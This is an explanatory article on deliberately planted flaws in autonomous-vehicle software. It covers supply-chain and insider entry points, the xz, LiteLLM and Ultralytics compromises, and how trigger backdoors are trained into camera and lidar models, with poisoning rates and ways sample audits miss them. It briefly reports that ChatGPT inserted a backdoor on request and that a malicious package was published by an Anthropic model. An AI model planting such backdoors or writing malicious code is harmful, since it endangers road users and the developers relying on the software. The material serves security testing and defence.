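# Planted flaws in autonomous-vehicle software: supply-chain and insider risk, and security testing of driving stacks

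## Driving software and what counts as a planted flaw

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software, which engineers call the driving stack, does some or all of the driving. The stack turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into steering, braking and acceleration. Parts of it are ordinary program code, and other parts are neural networks. Developers train these networks on large sets of recorded examples instead of writing them line by line, and the result is a file of numbers that people cannot simply read through.

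A planted flaw is a defect that someone deliberately hid in driving software. That person might work for the carmaker or a supplier, or might have broken into the carmaker's systems. For example, a model that reads road signs might recognize every stop sign except those with a particular yellow sticker, which it labels as speed-limit signs. The car could pass years of test drives and then fail to stop at a junction once someone puts that sticker on the stop sign.

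It is unclear how serious the threat of planted flaws is. In 2021, Dede, Hamon and colleagues wrote in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, that the known threats to the AI parts of vehicles came from theory and laboratory experiments, but that wider deployment could quickly change this. The case for testing driving software specifically for planted flaws rests on four claims: that such a flaw can get in, that it would cause crashes, that ordinary tests would miss it, and that better tests exist. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true, and all of them depend on how the software works and what counts as a planted flaw.

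### From a stop sign to the brakes

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stop sign 60 metres ahead.

Perception comes first, starting with a camera image stored as a grid of numbers. A convolutional neural network slides many small filters across the image, each tuned to a pattern such as an edge or a shape. It outputs a box around part of the image, the label "stop sign" and a score for how well the label fits. Road signs are hard for these networks to recognise because, as Dede and colleagues point out, small objects can be lost when the network compresses the image. Direct sun, heavy rain and stickers make recognition worse. A tracking component then matches the box with boxes in later frames, and a localisation component estimates the car's own position on a map.

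Prediction forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds. At this junction, those road users are mostly cross traffic.

Planning has three levels, which are route, behavioural and motion planning. Here the route is already fixed. Behavioural planning can use a state machine, which is a list of possible behaviours with rules for switching between them. The detected sign switches the car from following its lane to stopping before the junction, and a clear junction later switches it to driving on. Motion planning turns "stop" into a series of positions and speeds. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d, here about 1.6 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking.

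Control carries out the plan. Many times a second, a controller compares the measured speed with the planned one and issues a brake or throttle command. A common design is the PID controller, whose formula fits on a line:

command = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error + Kd × rate of change of the error

The three K values are constants that engineers tune, often from recorded driving data.

In this design, the layers after perception work from a list of objects rather than the image. If the list contains a speed-limit sign where a stop sign stands, the planner computes a trajectory through the junction that is sensible given the list, and the controller follows it accurately. A second source of information can catch the error. Many stacks use detailed maps, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes as easing the load on perception, and a map may already list the stop sign.

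Flaws can be planted in the controller as well as in perception. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues altered the driving data that engineers use to derive the controller's constants. The tuned controller behaved normally in everyday traffic but amplified one particular rhythm of speeding up and slowing down. When an attacker drove in that rhythm ahead of a car with the altered adaptive cruise control, the car crashed every time. The same manoeuvre caused no crashes with a clean controller.

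Some stacks do not have such clear layers. End-to-end stacks map sensor data directly to a plan and sometimes to control commands. By contrast, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, two widely used open platforms, keep detection, tracking and prediction in separate modules, according to *To New Beginnings* (2025). *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (January 2026) still described the state of the art as predominantly modular. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most systems labelled end-to-end still keep internal structure, and that they share joint training around the final driving behaviour.

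Joint training can leave fewer intermediate results to inspect for a planted flaw. The attack in *BadDreamer* (2026) targets a world model, a network that predicts the next stretch of video. Poisoned training clips cause it to predict a clear road whenever the trigger is present. The component that chooses the car's path then plans no evasive move, even though the attacker never touched that component or its training labels.

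It is hard to know how closely any of this matches the cars on sale, because Dede and colleagues relied mainly on published research and say that carmakers release little about what they install.

### How a perception model is made and released

Companies send out vehicles to record ordinary traffic, and people, usually helped by software, label the recordings by drawing a box around each sign and naming it. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the labelled images through the network, compares the output with the labels and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference. Developers often enlarge the data by applying random transformations to existing images. After training, they measure accuracy on images they held out. Few teams train a network from scratch, and models already trained by other companies are now part of the automotive supply chain.

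The trained network is usually too large or too slow for the computer in a car, so engineers convert it, typically by storing its numbers at lower precision and compiling it for a specific chip. The developers first measured accuracy on the original network, so they have to measure it again on the converted file. During integration, engineers then connect the model to tracking and planning, choose settings such as the minimum score a detection needs to reach the planner, and test the whole system in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

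Before release, the manufacturer signs the package by using a secret key to compute a digital signature, which each vehicle checks before installing anything. The manufacturer then sends the package wirelessly as an over-the-air update, possibly to every car of that model. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the package and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the contents before signing, so a package containing a model trained on tampered images would still pass the check.

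### Three marks of a planted flaw

Computer security researchers have never agreed on what a backdoor is. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, complained that the field had relied on "know it when I see it" for decades, and proposed calling a mechanism a backdoor if it works against the purposes its maker disclosed, runs without the owner's consent, and is controlled by an undisclosed party. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, define a backdoor as an intentional construct, known to the system's implementer but not its end-user, that compromises the security the user expects.

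Both definitions grew out of cases where the attacker gains access, such as through a password that opens a router. Someone who plants a flaw in a sign detector instead gains influence over where a car goes and when it stops, so three criteria fit driving software better.

A planted flaw is one that someone put in deliberately. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) sorts flaws by whether they were deliberate, because the remedies differ. If most serious flaws are accidents, more code review and testing should reduce them. If most are malicious, those measures are much less likely to help, and money may be better spent on trustworthy staff and on penetration testing, in which hired experts attack the system.

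**Concealment** means that at least one party that relies on the software does not know about the defect. A carmaker can hide a function from owners, a supplier can hide one from the carmaker, and an employee can hide one from everyone else.

**The planter controls when the flaw acts**, either on the spot with a sticker or in advance with a date or a place. Zdziarski's test is stricter. He did not count the MyDoom worm as a backdoor, because nobody could control it after its release, and a flaw that disabled emergency braking on a fixed date would fail his test for the same reason. That exclusion makes little sense for road safety, so choosing the moment in advance counts as control here. Control over timing also separates a planted flaw from crude sabotage, such as making brakes always respond late. Testing will reveal that kind of fault but may miss a defect that acts only on the chosen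 occasion.

Planted flaws come in two forms. One is the backdoor in the narrow sense, which stays inactive until its trigger appears. Thomas and Francillon break it into an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state that the attacker reaches. In the stop-sign case, the input source is the camera, the trigger is the sticker, the payload is the switch to a wrong label, and the car's failure to stop takes the place of the privileged state. In ordinary code, such a backdoor is plain to anyone who finds the right line, often a comparison with a fixed secret value. All eleven real-world backdoors they tabulated had such an explicit path, so their makers could not credibly claim that the flaws were accidental.

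The other form is a deliberate weakness that looks like an ordinary bug, such as a missing length check in the code that reads incoming messages, which lets a knowledgeable attacker take over the program. Thomas and Francillon call this a deniable backdoor and conclude that technical analysis alone cannot distinguish it from an accidental vulnerability. Proof of intent has to come from other evidence, such as the code's change history and whether the author had a legitimate reason for the edit.

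A backdoor in a neural network can combine the precision of the first form with much of the deniability of the second. A model trained to respond to a sticker has a precise trigger, but the trigger does not appear in any line of code. The model contains only parameters, like any other model, and its maker could blame the response on mislabelled images.

### Bugs, adversarial examples and break-ins

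Three other things can make a car miss a stop sign.

| Kind of failure | Where the weakness comes from | What sets it off | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Someone inserts it before release | A trigger or method the planter knows | A sticker that the model was trained to misread |
| Accidental bug | Mistakes or gaps in the data | Chance | Snow covering part of the sign |
| Adversarial example | Limits of an honestly trained model | An input crafted to exploit those limits | A pattern computed to mislead that model |
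| Remote break-in | A security hole in the finished vehicle | The intruder's commands | An intruder overrides the brake command |

Dede and colleagues give a snow-covered sign as an example of the unusual conditions in which AI systems fail. Nobody chose to put the snow there or benefits from it.

Adversarial examples are easier to confuse with planted flaws, since both may involve a sticker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), separates them by stage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the input to an already trained model. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker also controls some of the training data, and adds the same pattern to the training samples and later to the input. NIST adds that an attacker can use control of the source code instead of the training data, particularly when a company has outsourced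 its training. The sticker alone therefore does not show which attack took place. An attacker facing a clean model has to search for a pattern that happens to work, while one planting a backdoor can choose almost any pattern and train the model to respond to it. The same sticker would normally do little to a cleanly trained copy of the model. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) also classes attacks by where the malicious behaviour entered, regardless of whether the trigger later arrives through a camera.

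A remote break-in targets a car that left the factory with no planted defect. The distinction between a break-in and a planted flaw is less clear when hackers take over an update service. Zdziarski holds that such a service is compromised but is not itself a backdoor, which seems right. But if the hackers use the service to send out a perception model altered to malfunction when a sticker is in view, that model contains a planted flaw, and the break-in was the means of delivering it.

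### Hard cases

*A developer password left in by mistake* is an accident on the three marks, though a dangerous one. The programmer meant to write the password but not to ship it, and nobody is hiding it. Landwehr and colleagues would class such a maintenance feature as an intentional but non-malicious flaw. Thomas and Francillon treat any hard-coded login bypass as unambiguously intentional, and they observe that manufacturers often describe backdoors as leftover debugging functions. An outside examiner has good reason to start from Thomas and Francillon's position, because the password alone doesn't show why it was left in.

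An *undisclosed remote-access function* counts as a planted flaw, whatever the motive, because somebody built it deliberately, the owner does not know about it, and somebody else decides when to use it. It counts even if it works exactly as designed, because the owner never agreed to the design. Zdziarski examined a similar case, an undocumented iPhone service that bypassed backup encryption and that Apple later described as a diagnostic tool. He judged that it ran without consent and was open to undisclosed parties, but left open whether Apple had meant to undermine its own encryption. For a car, it is enough that somebody built the function deliberately and did not tell the owner. If the function were fully disclosed, it would no longer count as a planted flaw, but it would be no safer.

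A real bug that an engineer notices and keeps quiet about is concealed, and the engineer has control over it if they know how to trigger it, but nobody planted it. Strictly, it is not a planted flaw until the engineer acts to preserve it, for instance by closing the bug report as resolved or removing the test that would expose it. Any of this is hard to prove. Zdziarski allows that a manufacturer might leave a mechanism vulnerable on purpose, but concedes that this is difficult to demonstrate in practice.

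### Safety testing and security testing

Safety testing measures how a vehicle copes with traffic, weather, wear and honest mistakes, so a failure that almost never occurs matters little. Security testing assumes an intelligent adversary who searches for that rare failure, or has built it in, and then makes it happen. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo add "and nothing else" to every specification, so the tester has to look for behaviour that should never occur.

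## How a planted flaw can enter: data, suppliers, build tools and staff

Many groups contribute to a driving stack, including data sellers, labelling firms, volunteers who maintain open-source software and the carmaker's own staff. Someone who wants to plant a flaw needs access through only one of them. Attackers have repeatedly broken into open-source packages and build systems, while the evidence for tampering with training data comes from laboratory work and break-ins in other industries. The table follows the software from the first recordings to the finished update.

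| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker could change | Check that would normally notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet and purchased data | The company's data store or a seller's systems | The images, and which scenes appear in them | Checksums taken at recording; accuracy on held-out images |
| Labelling contractors | An ordinary labeller's account | Boxes and labels | A second labeller; spot checks |
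| Downloaded pretrained weights | An account on a model-sharing site, or control of the publisher's | The network's numbers or its operations | A checksum from the publisher; tests after further training |
| Model conversion | The machine or tool that converts the model | The file that goes into the car | Running both versions on the same images |
| Open-source packages | A maintainer's trust, password or publishing token | Code on developers' machines or in the car | Fixed versions; malware scanners; other users |
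| Build server | The server, or files that it reuses | The finished program, with the source untouched | An independent rebuild |
| Update server | The server and the signing key | The package that every car installs | The car's signature check, if the attacker lacks the key |

### Recordings and labels

An outsider can influence what a fleet records by putting things beside the road, but this alone usually does little to poison the training data, because a labeller who sees a stop sign with a yellow sticker still marks it as a stop sign. The attacker also has to cause the sign to be mislabelled, which requires access to the stored data or to the people who label it.

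A carmaker that buys training data depends on the seller's security as well as its own. In April 2026 Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Nolan reports theft but does not report that any data was altered, and names no carmaker among the customers. Intruders who can read a database also may not be able to edit it. But if they did edit a seller's data before delivery, the buyer would have no earlier copy to compare it with.

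Labelling contractors can plant a flaw without breaking in because their job is to change labels. Companies usually control quality by rechecking a sample, which works well against careless labellers but not against a careful saboteur. Suppose a set has a million labels, and a contractor deliberately mislabels 200 stop signs that all carry the same sticker. If honest labellers get 1% wrong and auditors recheck 2% of the set, the auditors will find about 200 honest mistakes and about four deliberate ones. Unless somebody notices the shared sticker, those four will look like the other mistakes, and the remaining 196 will stay in the data. Giving every image to two labellers is a stronger check because both would have to make the same error, but someone who can edit the merged file afterwards can bypass it.

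Accuracy tests may also miss the sabotage. Developers often take their test images from the same labelled pool as their training images, so the test set can contain sabotaged labels too. The test then counts a misread sign as correct.

### Downloaded networks and their conversion

Teams that start from another company's network usually fine-tune it, training it further on their own images. Whoever trained the original could have planted a backdoor in its parameters, or weights. An attacker could also upload a tampered copy to a model-sharing site. Some file formats, such as Python's Pickle, also allow a cruder attack, because opening the file can run code hidden inside it. The developer can use a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, to check whether a copy matches the one the publisher released, but this doesn't help if the publisher planted the flaw.

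HiddenLayer, a company that sells software for scanning models, tested whether fine-tuning removes an existing backdoor. For its study, *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) took a small network of the kind a security camera might use to decide whether a person is in view. They gave it a backdoor that makes it report nobody whenever a coloured square appears in the image. They made one version by retraining the network on images with the square and the wrong label. They made the other, using a method HiddenLayer calls ShadowLogic, by editing the computation graph, the list of operations the network applies to an image. They added a branch that replaces the network's answer when the square is present.

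| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Rate at which the trigger image produced the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Backdoor by retraining | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on clean images | 77.3% | 35.7% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.8% | 100% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on clean images | 77.4% | 100% |

Ring and Divyanshu's figures indicate that a short round of fine-tuning removed essentially the whole effect of the first backdoor. They say it more than halved the effect, but even the clean network gave the wrong answer on 36% of the images with the square. The fine-tuning did nothing to ShadowLogic, because fine-tuning adjusts weights and leaves the added branch alone. The retrained version was also crude. It lowered ordinary accuracy by nine points, which would worry any developer. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* describes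 a more careful attack, INFUSE, that aims to persist through fine-tuning, so developers can't rely on fine-tuning to clean a network they don't trust.

The ShadowLogic backdoor still worked after Ring and Divyanshu converted the network from PyTorch, a framework for training, to ONNX, an exchange format, and to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for running networks quickly on its chips. A converter is supposed to preserve what a network computes, so it will preserve an extra branch along with everything else. The result matters mainly because many developers regard these formats as safe. They are safer than Pickle in that they don't depend on running arbitrary Python code, but a developer can't tell from the format what the network inside has been built to do.

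Someone with access to the machine that converts the network could add such a branch. Comparing the outputs of the original and converted networks on the same images would not reveal it unless the images included the trigger. Comparing their lists of operations is a better check, because the extra branch appears there. HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in the threat, and its post ends by recommending its own scanner. The experiment involved no vehicle or driving model. HiddenLayer added the square digitally in a fixed corner of the image, and its colour had to match almost exactly, which a sticker seen through a windscreen in changing light would rarely do.

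### Open-source packages

Programmers build on thousands of free components that other people maintain, and an attacker who gets into one of them reaches everyone who installs it. The attack on xz Utils, a compression library in most Linux systems, took more than two years. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs it from the project's change history and mailing lists. One volunteer had maintained xz since 2009. In October 2021 a newcomer began to contribute, while other accounts, probably fake, put pressure on the maintainer through the mailing list. The newcomer had permission to change the code by 2022, did most of the maintenance in 2023, including translations and the build system, and shipped a backdoor in early 2024.

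The attacker hid the main payload in files that looked like test data, which are normal in a compression library like xz. The instruction that pulled the payload into the finished program was missing from the public code repository and appeared only in the release archives that Linux distributions download, as Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. The target was OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but several distributions had modified it in a way that loaded xz indirectly. The backdoor let an attacker run commands on a vulnerable server without logging in, as Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*.

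Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor partly by luck. Logins on his machine were using too much processor time, and when he measured them they took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Ordinary debugging might have missed the cause because the backdoor stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools.

The backdoor could have spread widely, since nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz, according to an analysis cited in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). It spread much less because Freund found it while the bad versions were mostly in pre-release distributions. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, listed Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux among the unaffected systems. None of these accounts reports an affected vehicle. The malicious build script also continued only on x86-64 processors, which are standard in servers,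 whereas many in-car computers use Arm chips, so a carmaker's training and build servers would have been more exposed than its cars.

TeamPCP, a criminal group, worked much faster. It compromised Trivy, a security scanner made by the company Aqua, on 19 March 2026 and four more targets by 27 March, according to the dates in Help Net Security's *TeamPCP’s attack spree slows, but threat escalates with ransomware pivot* (2026). Aqua had replaced its passwords and keys after an earlier break-in, but not all at once. In Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua said the attackers could have used an old one that still worked to collect the new ones.

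One of the targets was LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI services. The malicious versions stole passwords and keys from machines that installed them. PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, removed them two and a half hours after the upload, but by then users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version available. Mercor traced its breach to this attack, so the damage had spread from a security scanner to a supplier of training data in about two weeks. The reports describe stolen credentials but do not mention altered driving software.

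Developers can protect themselves by fixing the exact version and checksum of every package they use. PyPI also recommends refusing packages that are only a few days old, and gives three days as an example. Such a wait would have kept out the bad versions of LiteLLM but not those of xz, because Freund had been seeing odd symptoms for weeks before he found the cause. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless developers make an exception for them.

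### Build and update servers

A build server turns source code into a finished program. Someone who controls it can change the program without changing the source, so reviewers who read the source won't find the change.

In December 2024 attackers compromised the build process of Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for detecting objects in images. Of these cases, it is the closest to a driving stack. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first malicious releases to the project's build cache, which stores files that automated builds reuse to save time. The attackers tampered with the cache, and the build process then packed their code into official releases. They published a second round of malicious releases with an old access token that the project had never revoked.

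*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the added code mined cryptocurrency and that people could download it for more than 12 hours. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that users noticed the package on PyPI differed from the source code on GitHub, and that one of them saw a processor running at 100%. Neither account reports a tampered detector or an affected vehicle. But attackers who could add a miner to an object-detection package could probably have changed how it trains or runs detectors instead.

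They would then have been much harder to catch. Both xz and Ultralytics were discovered partly because the malicious code used noticeable amounts of processor time. A network with a backdoor in its weights performs the same number of operations as a clean one, so nobody would see a slow login or a busy processor. Known incidents are therefore a poor guide to how many less noticeable ones exist.

The update server is the most attractive target, because a single package may reach every car of a model, but it may also be the hardest to exploit. An intruder who controls only the server can't make cars install a new package, since each car checks the manufacturer's signature first. The intruder could withhold updates or, if the cars don't check version numbers, offer an old signed package with a known fault. To plant something new, the intruder needs either the signing key or a way to get the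 file into the build before the manufacturer signs it. The first compromised Ultralytics releases were made the second way, and the project itself published the attackers' code. A carmaker that locks its signing key in special hardware is still exposed to this kind of attack if its build cache is open to many employees.

### Staff and coding agents

An insider, someone with legitimate access to the code, data, build system or update servers, does not need to break in. Davis Lu was a software developer at Eaton, a power-management company. According to the US Department of Justice, he planted a "kill switch" designed to lock out other users if his own account was no longer active in the company's directory. When Eaton put him on leave in September 2019, the code ran, and thousands of users around the world lost access. A federal jury convicted him in March 2025. The sabotage affected Eaton's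 internal computer systems, not software in vehicles.

Lu's switch meets all three marks of a planted flaw, since he wrote it deliberately, hid it and chose in advance when it would act. Anyone who read the code could easily have recognised it. The function's name contained his initials, and a second developer would have had good reason to ask why the login system depended on one employee's account.

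Code review, in which another engineer reads each change before it is merged, works best against flaws of this sort. It is weaker against a deliberate vulnerability that looks like an ordinary mistake, and it fails almost completely on files that nobody can read. PyPI advises projects not to let contributors add binary or opaque files, citing the xz backdoor. A driving stack can't fully follow that advice, because a trained network is an opaque file, but reviewers can still ask where the network came from and who trained it.

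Two-person approval blocks a change until a second authorised person agrees to it. This stops an employee from acting alone if the rule covers data, labels, build settings and releases as well as code, and if no single administrator can switch it off. The xz attack shows why the rule needs to cover releases. Przymus and Durieux found no sign that the attacker misused permission to write to the repository. The attacker instead slipped the decisive instruction into hand-assembled release archives. A second approver for repository changes might have questioned the strange test files, but would never have seen that instruction. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* therefore proposes having several people review each component, running it in isolation to observe its behaviour, and recording every signature in a public log. A second approval still gives little protection if the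 second person is complicit or approves everything without reading it.

Signing restricts who can release software and leaves a record of whose key they used. An engineer without the key can't send a private build to customers' cars, but can still put a flaw into the ordinary build and wait for a colleague to sign it in good faith. Signing also doesn't stop the person whose job is to sign from releasing a flawed build.

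AI coding agents, which write and submit code with limited supervision, are another kind of contributor. They may write malicious code on request. Ring and Divyanshu gave ChatGPT their network's code and told it to insert the ShadowLogic backdoor, and it did so. Agents may also cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a malicious package published by one of its models had run on 15 systems, in an incident that Anadolu Agency linked to misconfigured security tests. Attackers have also targeted the tools themselves. Malware that TeamPCP spread in May 2026 could restart itself through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and stored stolen data under an author name that imitated Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). A carmaker that uses coding agents should therefore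 apply two-person approval to their changes too, with people as the approvers. It also can't rely on the author name on a change to prove who or what wrote it.

### What signatures, inventories and rebuilds prove

After the LiteLLM attack, Schneier on Security's *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) listed software inventories, SLSA and Sigstore among the "really boring things" developers need to do. SLSA is a framework for recording how software was built, and Sigstore is a system for signing software and logging the signatures publicly. None of the three proves that the software is safe.

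As with over-the-air updates, a signature shows who released a file, not that the file is harmless. A provenance record adds a signed statement of which source and build process produced the file. These records helped investigators at Ultralytics. They showed that the first malicious releases had come through the project's normal build process, so the attackers must have tampered with the source or the build. The second round of malicious releases had no provenance records, which pointed to a stolen token.

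In May 2026 TeamPCP got malicious code past such a check. It hijacked the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, affecting 84 versions of 42 packages. The Hacker News reported that the malicious packages carried valid provenance records at SLSA's Build Level 3. The records were accurate because TanStack's own process had published the files. A carmaker that accepted any package with a valid record would have accepted these.

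A software inventory, or software bill of materials (SBOM), lists the components in a product and their versions. On the day Freund published his discovery, a carmaker with accurate inventories could have searched all its products for xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 within minutes. Before then, the inventories would have shown nothing unusual, because both versions were official releases. An inventory also won't help anyone find the models affected by a poisoned dataset if it lists the perception model and its version but leaves out the datasets, the labelling firms and the network the developers started from.

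A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Two parties can then build the program separately and compare the results, and a difference means something went wrong in at least one of the builds. The comparison would expose tampering like that in the first Ultralytics releases, as long as the second party didn't use the same poisoned cache.

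Comparing builds made from the xz release archive would not alone have exposed the backdoor, because everyone would have got the same backdoored library. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed the extra instruction. But Przymus and Durieux point out that release archives normally differ from the repository, so a difference alone was no cause for alarm. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* presents LiteLLM as another case in which the published package did not match its source. Projects could make comparing archives with repositories far more useful by generating the archives automatically, so that unexplained differences stand out.

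Trained networks are harder to reproduce than ordinary programs. Training usually begins from random values, and the chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Two untampered training runs on the same data can therefore produce different weights. Engineers can remove much of this variation, but doing so usually slows training. Conversion is easier to repeat, although some converters choose between equivalent operations by timing them on the chip, and engineers would have to lock those choices first. A second conversion from the same weights could then expose a branch that someone added on the conversion machine. However, if the backdoor came from the labels, even a perfectly repeatable training run would reproduce it.

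## How a hidden trigger works in a perception model

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoor attacks on image recognition and used a stop sign with a sticker as its driving example. In its scenario, a customer pays another company to train a network, tests it on private images, and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The company could return a network that passes the test and fails only when a secret trigger appears.

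### One network, two behaviours

The attacker has to fit both sign reading and sticker detection into the weights of one network, because the customer decides how the network is built and might notice an extra part. To explain the idea, Gu and colleagues use two networks instead, one that reads signs and one that detects the sticker. A final step outputs "speed limit" if the sticker is detected and otherwise passes on the sign reader's answer.

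A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how a hidden trigger can work. Near its output, a typical network computes a score for each label by adding up weighted signals from the layer below, then outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose a stop sign scores 8 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", and one signal, which equals 1 when a yellow sticker is in view and 0 otherwise, has a weight of 12 in the speed-limit score. With the sticker, the "speed limit" score rises to 13, so the network outputs that label instead of "stop". Without it, the signal is 0 and the scores don't change.

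Nobody has to set that weight by hand, because training finds it while reducing the network's total error, called the loss. On a poisoned training set the loss has two parts:

total loss = Σ loss(f(x), y) + λ × Σ loss(f(x′), y′)

The left sum covers the clean examples, where x is an image, y is its correct label and f(x) is the network's output. The right sum covers the triggered examples, where x′ is an image containing the trigger and y′ is the label the attacker chose. The number λ sets how much a mistake on a triggered image counts compared with one on a clean image.

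In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the loss for their attack without a weight, which is the same as setting λ to 1. An attacker who can only tamper with data cannot change this value directly. Training treats every image alike, so the attacker can make the triggered part count for more only by adding more triggered images. An attacker who controls the training, like the one in *BadNets*, can raise λ directly. In some *BadNets* experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings before the network would learn both tasks.

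The clean and triggered parts of the loss seldom conflict because they are computed on different images. Training can reduce the triggered part without affecting the clean part by adjusting weights that matter only when the sticker is present. The two parts can conflict when the trigger also appears in clean data. If honest labellers have marked many stickered stop signs as stop signs, the training set contains near-identical pictures with different labels, and no set of weights can fit them all. A rare trigger is therefore easier to train, and it is also less likely to be activated by accident.

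Gu and colleagues examined their backdoored networks and found that some first-layer filters in the one that read handwritten digits responded specifically to the trigger. The network that read traffic signs had no such filters, which they attribute partly to the many sizes and angles at which signs appear. But three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the image. These neurons still responded to the trigger after Gu and colleagues retrained the network's final layers to read Swedish signs. The retrained network read 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, read 70.2% of the triggered signs correctly.

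### Success rates and clean accuracy

Researchers judge a backdoor mainly by its attack success rate and the system's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of cases containing the trigger in which the system does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the system's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which the attacker needs to keep close to that of a system trained without the backdoor.

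An illustrative example shows how close is close enough. An attacker poisons 1,000 of 100,000 training images, or 1%. Trained on untouched data, the network would have scored 95.0% on the developer's 10,000 clean test images. The poisoned version scores 94.8%, which amounts to 20 extra mistakes. Any score measured on a limited sample varies by chance, and the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is here

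√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

The drop of 0.2 points is smaller than one standard error, so the developer can't distinguish it from chance variation. The test set would need about 47,500 images for a drop of that size to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, the developer would need to know what the clean network would have scored. Running the clean and poisoned networks on the same images would give a more precise comparison, but a developer who doesn't suspect anything has only the poisoned network.

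The clean score also doesn't measure how well the trigger works. None of the 10,000 test images contains the sticker, so the developer would get 94.8% whether the attack succeeded 5% or 95% of the time.

Success rates from different experiments are hard to compare because researchers variously count whole signs, points along a lane, pixels or single lidar scans. The rates can also include mistakes that a network without a backdoor would have made, as in HiddenLayer's test with the coloured square. Adding the yellow square to images reduced the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' clean sign reader from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because the square hides part of the sign.

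### The traffic-sign experiment

For the sign experiment, Gu and colleagues used a public set of 8,612 images of American signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a small picture onto stop signs in the training images and changed the labels of those signs to "speed limit". They tried three pictures, each scaled to about the size of a Post-it note on the sign.

| Network | Clean accuracy, average over the three sign types | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs only | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
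|---|---|---|---|
| Trained honestly | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three backdoored networks would pass a validation test. This is fair for average accuracy, at least for the networks triggered by the square and the flower. But the networks became noticeably worse at reading speed-limit signs, by 12 points for the one triggered by the bomb. A developer who checked each type of sign separately would probably have asked what had gone wrong, though a backdoor would not have been the obvious explanation.

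In a small physical test, Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger pasted into images by software can also work as a real object, but the test didn't measure how often it would work from a moving car.

### Lidar

In 2022, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues extended the idea from cameras to lidar and tested it with real cars in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. The attacker contributes some of the training data and knows which type of network the developer uses, but has no access to the training itself. In the simpler version of the attack, the poisoned scans contain cars with an object on the roof, and the attacker removes the boxes that mark those cars as vehicles. The network learns to ignore a car with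 such an object on its roof.

After poisoning 14% of the training scans, the researchers drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a Honda sedan, from 30 metres to 5 metres away. With a cargo bag or an exercise ball on its roof, the Honda went undetected in 89 to 97% of scans. The bag worked almost as well when the Honda was moving. In tests on recorded data, poisoning 2% of the scans hid more than half of the targeted vehicles.

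A car with no box around it is easy to spot in training data, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also made a less visible version. They attached the trigger to clusters of points that the network processes much like a car but that don't look like one to people. When they asked 50 volunteers to find all the vehicles in these scans, only 13.5% of the responses correctly identified the fake vehicles. This suggests that labellers checking by eye would miss most of them, although the volunteers came from an online survey platform and were not professional lidar labellers.

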